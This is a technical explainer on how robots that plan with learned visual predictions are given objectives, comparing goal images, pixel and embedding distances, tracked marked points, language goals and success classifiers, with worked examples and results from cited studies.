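# Goal images, learned distances and success classifiers as objectives for robots that plan with visual predictions

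## How a robot plans toward a goal with predicted images

A robot that plans with visual predictions uses a learned model to predict what its camera would show after each of many possible sequences of actions. A formula scores each prediction, and the robot carries out the sequence with the lowest score. Someone who wants a block on the far side of a table may supply only a photograph of the table with the block already there as the goal.

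Control engineers were already choosing actions by predicting their outcomes in the 1960s and 1970s, as Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) note in *stable-worldmodel*, a paper about a shared software platform for the field. They mostly used handwritten equations or simulators. Such equations are hard to write for a bin of unfamiliar objects, so researchers now train neural networks on recordings instead. In *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) identify vision-language-action models, rather than planning, as the leading approach in robot manipulation. These networks turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Planning is attractive because people can choose the goal after training.

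### Predictors that learn without a task

A world model is a learned model that predicts what a robot will observe after given actions, or a compressed version of that observation. World models come in two main designs.

A video prediction model takes the current camera image and a sequence of actions, and predicts the frames that should follow. Finn and Levine (2016), in *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion*, used one to push objects with a real robot. Ten arms first made 50,000 random pushes in bins of 10 to 20 objects. Finn and Levine then trained the network to minimize the squared pixel error between its predicted frames and the frames the cameras had recorded. The pushes weren't labeled as good or bad, because no goal had been set yet.

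A latent world model predicts embeddings instead of pictures. An embedding (or latent) is a list of numbers that the model's encoder computes from an image. The model's predictor takes the current embedding and an action and outputs the next embedding. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to 192 numbers. Its model, LeWM, has since served as the test bed for many studies of planning objectives. Training pushes the predicted embedding to match the embedding of the frame that actually came next. An encoder that gave every image the same embedding would make these predictions perfect but useless, so LeWM's training includes a second term that keeps the embeddings spread out. Models of this type are called joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs.

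In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues trained a predictor for a real arm on about 62 hours of video, without any information on which task the arm was attempting or whether it had succeeded. The recordings included failed attempts, which are as useful as successful ones for learning what an action does to an object.

### One planning cycle

After training, the networks stay as they are. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) sets out the usual arrangement: encoder and predictor remain fixed, and the robot plans, acts and plans again until it reaches the goal or runs out of permitted steps. At each planning step the problem is this:

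choose actions a₁, …, a_H to minimise C(predicted outcome, goal)

The planning horizon H is the number of steps that the planner predicts. The planning cost C is the number that the planner minimises when it compares predicted outcomes. In LeWM and many other latent planners, C applies only to the outcome after the last step. Other planners add up a cost for every predicted step, which favours plans that make progress early.

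One cycle then runs as follows.

1. The camera takes a picture of the scene.
2. The planner draws a set of action sequences at random from a sampling distribution, usually a bell curve for each action in the sequence.
3. The predictor computes the outcome of each sequence.
4. The cost C gives each outcome a number.
5. The planner keeps the few cheapest sequences and refits the distribution to them, so that its centre and spread become theirs. It then returns to step 2 and samples again, for a fixed number of rounds.
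6. The robot executes the start of the final plan.
7. The camera takes a new picture, and the cycle begins again.

Steps 2 to 5 are the cross-entropy method (CEM). In the outer loop, called model-predictive control (MPC), the robot plans a short sequence of actions, executes the start of it, observes the result and replans.

CEM uses only the values of the cost C, so C does not have to be smooth or have a gradient. Almost anything that a computer can evaluate on a predicted outcome can serve as C. However, CEM may find a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall, and it works poorly when the number of possible actions is large.

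*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) runs LeWM for 30 rounds, testing 300 candidate action sequences in each round and keeping the best 30. Each plan therefore requires 9,000 predicted outcomes, which take about half a second to compute on one graphics card.

The robot replans because its predictions can be wrong. To predict several steps ahead, the predictor uses each output as its next input, so small errors accumulate. A longer horizon therefore lets the robot plan further ahead but makes its predictions less reliable. How often the robot replans is a design choice. The V-JEPA 2 arm replans after every action. LeWM's standard set-up predicts five steps of five actions each, and the simulated agent executes all 25 actions before replanning.

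### Two rounds of the search by hand

Suppose a block sits at 0 cm on a ruler, with a gripper 2 cm behind it. The gripper must close that gap before it touches the block, so a push of 12 cm moves the block 10 cm, and a push of less than 2 cm doesn't move it. Suppose also that the predictor has learned this relationship exactly. The goal is to move the block to 10 cm, and C is the squared distance, in centimetres, between the block's predicted position and the goal. A plan is a single number, the length of the push.

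The correct push is 12 cm, but CEM can search for it only by trying pushes and comparing their costs. The first sampling distribution is centred at 7 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The planner draws six candidates per round and keeps three.

| Round 1: push (cm) | Predicted position | Cost | Round 2: push (cm) | Predicted position | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 7 | 5 | 25 |
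| 3 | 1 | 81 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 | 3 | 49 | 11 | 9 | 1 (kept) |
| 8 | 6 | 16 (kept) | 12 | 10 | 0 (kept) |
| 11 | 9 | 1 (kept) | 13 | 11 | 1 (kept) |
| 14 | 12 | 4 (kept) | 14 | 12 | 4 |

After the first round, the planner keeps the pushes of 8, 11 and 14 cm. Their mean is 11 cm and their standard deviation is about 2.4 cm, so the planner samples the second round from a bell curve with those values. It then keeps pushes of 11, 12 and 13 cm, which raises the mean to 12 cm and reduces the standard deviation to about 0.8 cm. If the search stops here, the plan is a push of 12 cm.

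Suppose the arm stalls early and leaves the block at 8 cm. Under MPC, the next picture shows the block at 8 cm with the gripper touching it, and the new search finds a further push of 2 cm. A robot that relied on its earlier prediction would stop at 8 cm as if the task were finished.

### The cost is a separate part

In the worked example, the goal is used only to compute the costs. If the goal is moved to 2 cm and nothing else changes, the six first-round predictions stay the same, but their costs become 4, 1, 1, 16, 49 and 100. The planner then keeps the pushes of 1, 3 and 5 cm, and the centre of the distribution drops to 3 cm instead of rising to 11 cm.

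Changing C itself has the same kind of effect. With the goal back at 10 cm and a glass just beyond the 11 cm mark, the squared distance gives a cost of 4 to the outcome at 12 cm, where the glass is knocked over, and 16 to the outcome at 6 cm, where it is intact, so the accident counts as the better result. If 1,000 is added to the cost of any outcome past 11 cm, the planner instead keeps the pushes of 5, 8 and 11 cm, with a mean of 8. The predictor is unchanged, and the planner avoids the glass only because of the penalty added to C.

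Research software has the same division. In the stable-worldmodel platform of Maes and colleagues, a search routine such as CEM requires only that a world model have a function, `get_cost`, that returns a number for a proposed action sequence. The routine can use any model with that function to control a robot, however the model computes the number.

In *Visual Foresight*, Ebert, Finn and colleagues (2018) trained one kind of video model on a robot's unsupervised handling of objects, then planned with three different kinds of cost. You and colleagues kept LeWM's encoder, predictor and search and changed only the formula for the cost, C. Success rates rose on all four of their test tasks, though not at every distance to the goal. So even with a good predictor, the choice of cost still affects how well planning works.

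The predictor generates possible futures, and the objective C ranks them. This separation is less clean in a latent world model than in a video model, because C receives embeddings that contain only what the encoder keeps. If the encoder drops the colour of a block, no formula applied to the embeddings can specify the red one. The next question is how much of what a person wants can be expressed in C.

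Three kinds of cost are in common use:

- An image distance compares the predicted picture with a goal image, a picture of the desired final scene, pixel by pixel. A related version follows a few chosen points in the picture and measures how far they end up from where they should be.
- An embedding distance passes the goal image through the encoder and compares the two lists of numbers.
- A success classifier is a network that outputs the probability that an image or video shows the task done. The planner then prefers outcomes with a high probability, and it needs no picture of this particular scene in its finished state.

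### Planning cost and task success

A task succeeds when the intended result holds in the world, and someone or something has to judge this independently of the planning cost. The block example showed two ways a plan can have a low cost and still fail. When the arm stalled, the plan had a cost of 0 but the block stood 2 cm short, because the prediction was wrong. With the glass, the predictions were right but the cost ranked them badly. A perfect predictor would fix only the first problem. More searching doesn't fix the second either, since CEM moves toward whatever C gives a low cost, even if it doesn't achieve the task.

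With real robots, a person usually judges the result. Ebert and colleagues had someone mark where the objects lay after the robot finished, then measured the remaining distance to the goal. In simulation, a program can read the exact positions, which the planner never receives because it works from images. Much of the evidence from 2026 comes from four simulated tasks that Maes and colleagues used for LeWM. The criteria below are the ones that You and colleagues apply.

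| Task | What the agent has to do | When it counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | Move a point from one room to the other through the only doorway | The point is within 16 pixels of the goal position |
| Reacher | Turn a two-joint arm in a plane to a target pose | The joint angles are within 0.05 radians (about 3°) of the target |
| PushT | Push a T-shaped block into a target position and angle | Pusher and block are within 20 pixels of the goal pose, and the block's angle within 20° |
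| Cube | Pick up a cube with a robot arm and put it at a target place | The centre of the cube is within 4 cm of the goal position |

None of these criteria appears in LeWM's planning cost, which is the squared distance between two lists of 192 numbers. The test also counts an episode as solved as soon as the criterion holds, while the cost depends only on the end of the predicted plan. A plan that passes through the goal and then leaves it can therefore succeed in the test and still have a high cost.

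The tests normally take the start and goal images from the same recorded episode, with the goal a fixed number of steps after the start, often 25, and give the agent twice that many steps to reach it. Because the recording shows that the goal is reachable, a failure must come from the model, the objective or the search.

Even an independent success test can be wrong. In Reacher, the shoulder can turn a full circle and end in a pose that looks exactly the same, but the original LeWM test compares the raw angles and may record a failure. You et al. instead compare the angles on the circle, so a full turn makes no difference. They also discard problems whose start already meets the success criterion, since an agent could pass these by doing nothing. Citing earlier work by Sun et al., they report that 38% of randomly drawn Cube problems start out solved.

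## What a goal image can and cannot specify

A goal image shows one of the many table arrangements that would satisfy a person who asks for the fork to the right of the plate. Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018) give this example in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*. They call such an image a single instance of success and want robots to reason about the whole range of successful outcomes.

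The photograph shows only one of the states in which the task is done, and the planner looks for outcomes that resemble it. Some of the other states look quite different from the photograph, and some states look very similar to it even though the task isn't done. This mismatch exists before anyone chooses a way to measure distance.

### The fork and the plate

A goal image from a camera above the table might show a plate in the middle, a fork 3 cm to its right, a mug near the edge and the robot's arm folded away at the top.

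| Outcome | Compared with the goal image | Fork to the right of the plate? |
|---|---|---|
| Plate and fork both lie 20 cm further left | Both objects are in the wrong part of the picture | Yes |
| The fork is 8 cm from the plate | The fork has moved | Yes |
| The arm has stopped over an empty corner | The largest object in the picture is elsewhere | Yes |
| Someone has taken the mug and switched on a lamp | The mug is missing and most colours have changed | Yes |
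| The fork never left its starting place on the left | Everything matches except two small patches | No |
| The fork rests on the rim of the plate | The fork is a few centimetres off | No |
| A knife lies where the fork should be | A thin metal object is in the right place | No |

A better distance measure can correct some of these rows, for instance by giving less weight to lighting, but not all of them, because the photograph doesn't contain the necessary information. Another person might use the same picture to mean "put the fork in the middle of the table", and would reject the outcome in the first row. The two requests share a goal image but have different sets G, so no formula given only that image can rank outcomes correctly for both people.

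The missing information has to come from a source other than the goal image. Xie and colleagues train a classifier on earlier tasks, from which it can learn that relative positions matter and the arm's pose doesn't.

### Details that become part of the goal by accident

*CrayonRobo* (2025) cites redundant information in goal images as a reason some researchers use sketches or other visual prompts instead. The most awkward case is the robot's arm, which usually appears in photographs from the robot's own camera. A planner that compares whole images then treats the arm's pose as part of the goal.

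Standard tests can hide the problem. The PushT criterion given earlier also counts the pusher's final position, which is just where the pusher happened to stop in the recording. On the same task, *FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026) counts only the block, though with a stricter limit on its angle. The first criterion measures how well an agent reproduces a recorded state, so someone who only cares where the block ends up needs the second.

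### Alternatives, prohibitions and hidden contents

If a mug may hang on either of two hooks, a single goal image can show it on only one, and the objective doesn't reward the planner for using the other, even if something already occupies the first. Generating the target with a model can be worse. *Goal State Generation for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes a generated target that falls between the two acceptable positions, so the robot can't complete the task.

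Suppose a model is trained to minimise squared error, with half of its training examples on a hook at 0 cm and half on a hook at 10 cm. Predicting either hook gives an average squared error of (0 + 100)/2 = 50 cm², while predicting 5 cm gives 25 cm² every time. Training therefore favours a prediction in the empty space between the hooks.

A final image also can't specify what must happen on the way to the goal. If the robot should rinse a bowl before putting it in the sink, the last frame may look the same whether or not it rinsed the bowl. A person can supply a sequence of images to require certain intermediate states, but a sequence still can't forbid anything. If the last image shows an upright glass, the robot could still knock the glass over and stand it up again, or break a second glass outside the camera's view. As in the ruler example, a prohibition needs its own term in the planning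 cost.

With hidden contents the limit is exact. Let o(s) be the picture that the camera takes of state s. If a closed box looks the same with an orange in it (s₁) and without one (s₂), then o(s₁) = o(s₂), and so

C(o(s₁), goal) = C(o(s₂), goal)

for every possible cost C computed from that picture. A better encoder doesn't help, since it receives the same pixels in both cases. A robot with a memory of earlier frames might know that the orange went in, but the picture of a closed box still wouldn't tell the planner that the orange belongs there.

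*ImageInThat* (Mahadevan, Mutlu and colleagues, 2025) lets people instruct a robot by dragging objects around in a picture of a kitchen. A user who drags an orange onto a bowl can't be sure that the robot will put the orange inside, so the program adds a written caption to each picture. It also arranges the pictures on a timeline to show the order of the steps.

### A goal image that the planner can use

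A goal image can show the finished task correctly and still be useless to a planner that starts too far from it. Masip and colleagues tested LeWM on PushT with goal images from the ends of successful recordings. It solved 94.5% of problems that started 25 steps before the goal and 3.5% of those that started 75 steps before it. It solved none of the 256 problems that started from random positions and used the final frame of another successful episode as the goal. These results reflect several difficulties, including accumulated prediction errors, so they don't measure the effect of the image alone.

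Someone also has to obtain the goal image before the robot has done the task. Tests usually take it from a recording, but a real kitchen has no such recording. A person could set the table, photograph it and clear it again, but they would then have to do the robot's task themselves first. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) adds that a goal image may contain privileged information that wouldn't be available in use. For example, a photograph of the destination might reveal the layout of a room that the robot has never entered.

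The strongest results of *V-JEPA 2* with a real arm depend on more pictures than the phrase "a goal image" suggests. To pick up an object and place it elsewhere, the robot received three:

1. the gripper holding the object, as the target for the first 4 steps;
2. the object near its destination, for the next 10;
3. the object in its final place, for the last 4.

The planner in *V-JEPA 2* looked only one action ahead, and reaching for a cup does little to make the scene look like a picture of the cup somewhere else. A person worked out the order of the steps and supplied three pictures, one for each step. With these pictures, *V-JEPA 2* reports success in 80% of trials with a cup and 65% with a box, over ten trials per object in each of two laboratories. The paper lists its reliance on image goals as a limitation and suggests that language may be a more natural way to specify goals outside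 the laboratory.

The goal image should also be taken from the same position as the robot's camera. If the camera has moved so that everything now appears 5 cm further left, a correctly placed plate no longer matches the goal image, and the planner may push it 5 cm to the right to make it match.

The camera measurements in *V-JEPA 2* concern a different fault, in the predictor. The model has to infer from the image which way "forward" is for the arm, often without seeing the arm's base. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand, chose one that worked and kept it for all experiments. They then moved the camera around the table, from about 35 to 85 degrees from the robot's base, comparing the model's inferred movements with the real ones. The inferred directions were rotated from the real ones by an angle that changed almost linearly with the camera's position. For real movements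 of about 5 cm, the average error was about 1.6 cm. Moving the camera can therefore make the predictions less accurate, even with a new goal image taken from the new position.

### More pictures

The simplest extension is to supply several examples of success, g₁ to g_K, and use the distance to the nearest:

C = min over k of d(outcome, g_k)

Xie and colleagues gave their distance-based baselines five example images in this way. The rule works well for the two hooks, with one picture for each. It helps little with the fork, because five photographs with the plate in five places do not cover a sixth place, and each photograph also includes its own accidental arm pose. The minimum treats the examples as separate targets and does not use what they have in common.

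A second camera can show some of what the first can't see. From above, a fork held just over the table looks much like a fork lying on it, but a side view shows the gap. No camera angle shows what is inside the closed box. The predictor must also be able to handle both views. *V-JEPA 2* found that training on left and right cameras together made performance worse when the model wasn't told where each camera stood, and used only the left one.

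### Goal images made by editing

If nobody can photograph the finished scene, a person or a model can edit a picture of the present one. Because the edit starts from the present scene, the camera view matches and most irrelevant objects stay where they are. In a study with ten participants and four simulated kitchen tasks, Mahadevan and colleagues found that people needed 64.8% less time to give instructions by dragging objects in images than by writing text. A physical robot carried out such instructions only in a separate case study.

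Image generators can do the editing from a written instruction. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) mentions two earlier systems that do this, *SuSIE* and *DALL-E-Bot*. *GIFT* (2026) prompts its generator for a side-by-side picture, with the present scene on the left and the scene after the task on the right. The prompts can be long. In *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), much of the prompt is there to prevent accidental changes, because any unrequested change becomes part of the goal. It tells the image editor, GPT Image 2.5, not to mirror the robot or swap its arms, and a mask marks the only regions the editor may change.

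Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, measured what makes an edited image useful. In the simulator CALVIN, they gave goal images from nine generators to two fixed robot policies, which are networks that choose actions directly, without a planner. Their own method, SGE-Goal, marks where the object is, then where it should end up, and then paints the new image. Its training penalises changes outside the marked areas.

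| Source of the goal image | Success, one step | Success, five steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| True final frame | 73.6% | not run |
| SGE-Goal (best version) | 73.1% | 30.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 63.3% | 4.4% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 60.2% | 3.4% |
| The editor under SGE-Goal, without the extra training | 50.3% | 2.6% |

These figures are for the first policy, GR-MG. With the second policy, SGE-Goal's images did clearly worse than the true frame (29.2% against 39.0%). Across the generators, success with GR-MG correlated strongly with whether the picture changed the right object (rank correlation 0.92) and put it in the right place (0.90), but only weakly with photorealism (0.25). Errors also accumulate in longer tasks, because each generated picture becomes the starting point for the next edit.

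The ranking of the generators is less certain than the finding about what matters in a picture. On a second benchmark, built to resemble a real robot's workspace, Gemini 3 Pro Image came first with 12.5% against 10.4%, a difference of two episodes out of 96. Newer editors have since appeared, including the one that *Open-HumanWAM* uses. A policy may also have learned to ignore parts of a goal image, whereas a planner that compares whole embeddings has had no such training, so unrequested changes to the image could harm its performance more.

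A picture can also look convincing but be physically impossible, with a cup floating a centimetre above its shelf. *VerifLM* (2026) therefore extracts the position and orientation of one object relative to another from the edited image, corrects them, checks that the arrangement is physically valid, and uses the result as the target instead of the image. This also removes much of the accidental detail, such as the arm and the lighting. For the fork, the target would be a particular placement relative to the plate, wherever the plate is. That is closer to the request, though still narrower than "anywhere to the right".

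### Goals given in words

Some systems accept an instruction and still need a goal image. *Policy-Guided World Model Planning for Language-Conditioned Visual Navigation* (Chahe and Zhou, 2026) uses the instruction to choose which action sequences the planner samples first. This makes the search more efficient, but the goal image still defines success, because the planning cost is the distance to its encoding.

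Two studies from 2026 include the sentence in the planning cost. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to turn the current image's embedding and a sentence into a goal embedding, which the planner uses in place of the encoded goal image. Their benchmark gives every scene both a sentence and a picture, so the two can be compared directly. The objects are small, and the original LeWM solved only 3 of 1,200 trials with them, so the researchers first retrained LeWM with an additional loss.

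| Target given to the planner | Move to a zone | Push an object, medium | Push an object, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal image | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| One sentence describing the goal | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Three sentences, one per stage | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Three images, one per stage | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The hard pushes are better evidence than the medium ones, because a policy that ignores the goal and always moves in one direction solves 20% of the medium pushes and none of the hard ones. The network does respond to the words, since the pusher ended closer to the named zone in all 300 episodes when that zone was swapped with one of another colour. When the stage sentences used nouns absent from its training, success on the pushing tasks fell to 0.09 and 0.06.

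Strohm and colleagues also gave a similar network the goal image instead of the sentence, and it performed as well as the ordinary image-goal planner. They conclude that the drop in performance comes from turning a sentence, which describes a set of states, into one embedding.

*Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents LAGO, a system that turns an instruction into five target embeddings along the way to the goal. It was tested on instructions such as "reach the left of the dragon" in a grid world whose layout changes each time. The fork example involves the same kind of relation, and a goal image for it would have to be remade for every layout. The grid world also contains water that the agent can't leave once it has entered. At a distance of 10 steps, LAGO succeeded in 84% of trials, against 30% for a policy that imitated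 the same demonstrations. LAGO also beat the image-goal planners at that distance, but it failed as they did when it had only one target instead of five. Much of the gain therefore comes from the intermediate targets, and the result doesn't show that words make better goals than pictures.

Barbeau and colleagues also tried keeping the goal as text and having a vision-language model score how well each outcome matches it. Even with exact simulated futures, the best scorer they planned with trailed LAGO by 44 percentage points in the grid world and 7 in a manipulation task. They judged a larger scorer too slow to try in planning. At 0.45 seconds per image, it would take more than an hour to score LeWM's usual 9,000 candidates one at a time.

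Language goals need labelled training data that goal images don't. LAGO learned from 10,000 demonstrations labelled with instructions, and Strohm and colleagues rendered 40,000 scenes with a sentence for each stage. Language goals in both systems also keep the limits of pictures, because the network learns to reproduce the embedding of an actual image. If a user writes "the orange is in the closed box", the planner still receives the embedding of a picture of a closed box, which doesn't show the orange.

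## Comparing pixels and tracking chosen points

The most direct way to score a predicted picture is to subtract it from the goal image pixel by pixel, square the differences and add them up:

C = Σ over all pixels p of (predicted(p) − goal(p))²

Identical pictures have a cost of 0. The formula needs no training or labels, but it weights every pixel equally, and the objects people want moved are usually small.

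Suppose the arm covers 400 pixels and the object 40, and both differ from the table by 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Each mismatched pixel adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the total squared error. An object in the wrong place causes mismatches both where it is and where it should be, so it adds 80 × 0.25 = 20, while an arm in the wrong place adds 800 × 0.25 = 200.

In one plan, the arm pushes the object to its destination and stops beside it, well away from the arm's pose in the goal image. In another, the arm moves straight to its pose in the goal image without touching the object. The first plan has a cost of 200 and the second has a cost of 20, so the planner picks the second. Ebert and colleagues describe this as a common failure, in which the planner matches the arm and ignores smaller objects. Shadows can also dominate the cost. Photographing the goal without the arm doesn't solve the problem,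 because the arm's pixels then add 100 to the cost of any plan that ends with the arm in view.

### No direction from far away

Even without an arm in the image, the cost is a poor measure of how far the object still has to go. For an object 8 pixels wide and 5 high that lies to one side of its goal position, the cost is as follows.

| Distance from the goal position (pixels) | Mismatched pixels | Cost |
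|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 5 |
| 4 | 40 | 10 |
| 8 | 80 | 20 |
| 16 | 80 | 20 |
| 40 | 80 | 20 |

Once the object no longer overlaps its goal position, the cost stays at 20, so a push that brings it from 40 pixels away to 16 doesn't lower the cost. *Robustness via Retrying* (Ebert, Dasari and colleagues, 2018) makes this point about gradients. CEM doesn't use gradients, but it has the same difficulty because it has to rank the candidates. If they all leave the object at a cost of 20, the ranking depends only on the arm.

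Blurred predictions cause a third fault. As with the two hooks, training on squared error favours an average, so an object that could land in several places appears in the prediction as a faint smear. If the smear is too faint to see against the table, only the 40 pixels of the empty goal position add to the cost, which is 10. A push with an unpredictable result therefore gets a lower cost than a sharply predicted push that leaves the object 9 pixels from its goal, which has a cost of 20. A sharper video model would remove this fault but not the other two.

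Ebert and colleagues also considered a cost that still uses the whole image. A network estimates how far each pixel of the prediction would have to move to match the goal image, and the cost is the average of those distances. This cost distinguishes a 16-pixel displacement from a 40-pixel one, but the arm still dominates it because the arm covers more pixels than the object. If both are 10 pixels out of place, the arm's 400 pixels add 4,000 to the total distance and the object's 40 pixels add 400.

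### Marking a point and its destination

Finn and Levine replaced the goal image with two clicks by the user, first on a pixel of the object in the camera picture and then on the place where that pixel should go. No other pixel affects the objective.

The planner now has to predict where the marked pixel will go under each candidate action sequence. The video model already computes this, because it builds each new frame by moving the pixels of the previous one. For each position it outputs probabilities for movements to nearby positions, and the planner can apply the same probabilities to the marked point:

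1. Put a probability of 1 on the clicked pixel and 0 everywhere else.
2. Predict the pixel movements for the candidate's first action and spread the probability accordingly.
3. Repeat this for every further action up to the planning horizon.
4. Compute the cost from the resulting distributions.

Nobody has to label any movements for this. The model learned them because they help to predict the next frame.

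Suppose a candidate consists of two pushes to the right. For each push, the model predicts that the point moves 3 pixels with probability 0.8 and stays put with probability 0.2, because the gripper may slip past it. After two pushes, the point has moved 6 pixels with probability 0.64, 3 pixels with probability 0.32 and not at all with probability 0.04. If the destination is 6 pixels away, the expected remaining distance is 0.32 × 3 + 0.04 × 6 = 1.2 pixels.

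Finn and Levine did not yet use this expected distance. Their planner maximised the probability that the point would be exactly on its destination at the end of the horizon, which is 0.64 in the example. If the destination is 30 pixels away, that probability is 0 for every candidate, and the planner again has no direction. The expected distance still falls, from 30 pixels to 25.2. The later system of Ebert and colleagues therefore minimises the expected distance, added up over all predicted steps:

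C = Σ over steps t of E[distance between the marked point at step t and its destination]

Finn and Levine tested their planner on ten short pushing tasks, using images of 64 by 64 pixels. The marked pixel started an average of 5.10 pixels from its destination, and the planner reduced this distance to 2.52 pixels. The best simple alternative, which moved the gripper along the line from the marked pixel to the destination and kept correcting, reduced it to 3.19, and random movements reduced it to 4.05. The planner looked less than a second ahead, so these results concern quick reactive pushes.

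A user can specify more with several marks than with one. To turn an object, the user marks its two ends and gives them destinations in opposite directions. To protect an obstacle, the user marks it and sets its present position as the destination, which adds the separate cost term that a prohibition needs. Ebert and colleagues tested this with eight arrangements in which the robot had to push one object around another. The pushed objects ended 10.6 pixels closer to their destinations with their model, which could restore hidden objects by copying pixels from the first frame, but only 0.8 pixels closer with an older model that could not. The obstacles moved by 1 to 2 pixels with either model.

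### Finding the marked point again

After every action, the robot takes a new picture, and the planner has to find the marked point in it. Finn and Levine used optical flow, an algorithm that estimates how each pixel moved between two consecutive frames. When the arm passed in front of the object, the mark jumped to the arm, and the planner then moved the arm to the destination instead of the object. Another early method used the video model's prediction as the new position, but prediction errors accumulated until the planner lost track of the object.

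Ebert and colleagues instead compare each new picture with two fixed pictures, the one from the start of the task and a goal image. The user marks the object in both. This matching of pictures is called registration, and it works in five steps:

1. A network receives the current picture and the start picture. For every pixel of the start picture, it outputs an arrow to the matching place in the current one.
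2. The network does the same for the goal image.
3. The planner reads the arrows only around the marked pixels and takes their median. It now has two estimates of where the object is.
4. It gives each estimate a weight according to how well the colours at the two matched places agree.
5. It computes the expected distance to the destination from each estimate and uses the weighted average as the cost.

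The weights come from the photometric error e, the colour difference between the marked pixel and its match:

λ_start = (1/e_start) / (1/e_start + 1/e_goal)

and correspondingly for λ_goal. If the errors are 0.4 for the start picture and 0.1 for the goal image, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. A plan with an expected distance of 20 pixels by the first estimate and 5 by the second then costs 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8.

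Using two pictures helps because registration tends to fail when the object is far from its position in the reference picture. The start picture usually works better early in a push, and the goal image works better near the end. The goal image has a much smaller role here than in whole-image comparison, because it helps to locate one point and the arm's pose in it doesn't affect the cost. The weighting can go wrong if a second object has the same colour, because the wrong object then appears to be an excellent match.

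The registration network learned from the same unlabelled recordings as the video model. It learned to warp one frame to match the colours of another up to eight steps away. The recordings took 160 robot hours to collect and included 150 different objects.

### The pushing and multi-task tests

Ebert and colleagues tested how much relocation matters by having the robot push unfamiliar objects over two distances and varying how the system tracked the marked point.

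| How the system relocates the marked point | About 15 cm to the goal (15 tasks) | About 30 cm to the goal (20 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| The video model's own prediction | 83% | 20% |
| An off-the-shelf tracker from the OpenCV library | 83% | 45% |
| Registration | 83% | 66% |

An object counted as delivered if it ended within 15 pixels of its goal, or about 7.5 cm, so a 15 cm push succeeded once it had covered half the distance. This lenient limit may hide differences between the methods on those short pushes. At 30 cm, registration succeeded on about four more tasks out of 20 than the tracker did. In another test, where the robot could also grasp objects, the two performed about equally well. Registration's advantage over the video model's own prediction is better supported. In 50 simulated pushing tasks, registration again did far better than that method and came fairly close to a planner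 that received the object's true position from the simulator.

Relocating the chosen points also lets the robot try again after a failure. In one demonstration, a person knocked a stuffed animal out of the gripper, and the robot tried to grasp it again and brought it to the goal.

*Visual Foresight* adds a broader test, using one video model for ten difficult pushing and grasping tasks and six cloth-folding tasks. Ebert and colleagues report that the planner brought the marked pixel to within 15 pixels of its goal in 75% of trials, compared with 18.75% for a scripted controller that grasped the object at the marked pixel, lifted it and carried it to the destination. The script solved some of the folding tasks but almost none of the others. Because the script couldn't correct itself during a task, the researchers switched off the planner's registration and tracking. The result therefore supports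 the predictions and the distance cost but doesn't test registration. The script was a simple baseline, although it had a calibrated camera and the planner did not.

### What marked points leave out

Marked points suit requests of the form "put this there". The user doesn't need a photograph of the finished scene, and clutter elsewhere in the picture doesn't affect the objective. However, the objective also doesn't penalize a plan that breaks an unmarked glass.

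Relations between objects are harder to express. A user who wants the fork to the right of the plate has to choose one destination in the picture, and if someone moves the plate, the robot still takes the fork to the old place. A cost could use the fork's position relative to a second mark on the plate, but it would still specify one particular offset. Ebert and colleagues used a success classifier for such requests.

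The marked objects must also stay visible throughout. Ebert and colleagues say their method cannot handle putting an object in a box and closing it. Movement in depth is a milder problem, since a point that moves straight toward the camera hardly changes position in the image. They addressed this by marking the point in two camera views and combining the costs, which made it possible to specify lifting an object as a goal.

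A 2026 survey, *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, gives a similar assessment of models that predict motion instead of whole images. Their predictions show clearly whether an action moves an object toward its goal, but may leave out what the object is, its other attributes and fixed constraints in the scene.

### Point tracks as objectives since 2025

Recent planners that score the positions of points mostly work in three dimensions, with cameras that measure depth. The closest successor to the marked pixel comes from Huang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *PointWorld*. The user outlines an object on the screen and sets target positions for it. For the n points on that object, the task cost at each predicted step is

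(1/n) Σ over points i of ‖position of i − target of i‖²

The planner adds this up over 30 steps, or three seconds, together with penalties for long or unreachable arm movements and a small reward for staying near the object. It searches with model predictive path integral control (MPPI), a method related to CEM that averages all sampled plans, giving more weight to those with lower totals. The planner used the same trained model for eight kinds of real-world task, including pushing a book, folding a scarf, opening a microwave and sweeping with a broom. In the folding and sweeping tasks, the robot started out already holding the scarf or tool.

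PointWorld doesn't need to find its points again, because the robot carries out the whole plan without replanning. Replanning from a new picture would produce a new set of points, which the system would have to match to the old targets. Registration addressed this problem in 2018. Huang and colleagues also note that people still set the goals by hand, that thin objects such as pens and cables cause trouble, and that the model can't represent a lamp or screen being switched on, since no point moves.

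Ye, Worobel and colleagues (2026) do replan in *PointCast*, and they stress that each point must keep its identity, because a cost that compares only shapes would accept a cloth with the right outline but its corners swapped. They also found a training effect similar to the arm's dominance over pixel error. When they trained their model on overall shape instead of individual points, the average error over a whole cabinet fell from 9.66 to 6.51 mm, but the error on the moving door rose by 79% because the large motionless body outweighed the door in training.

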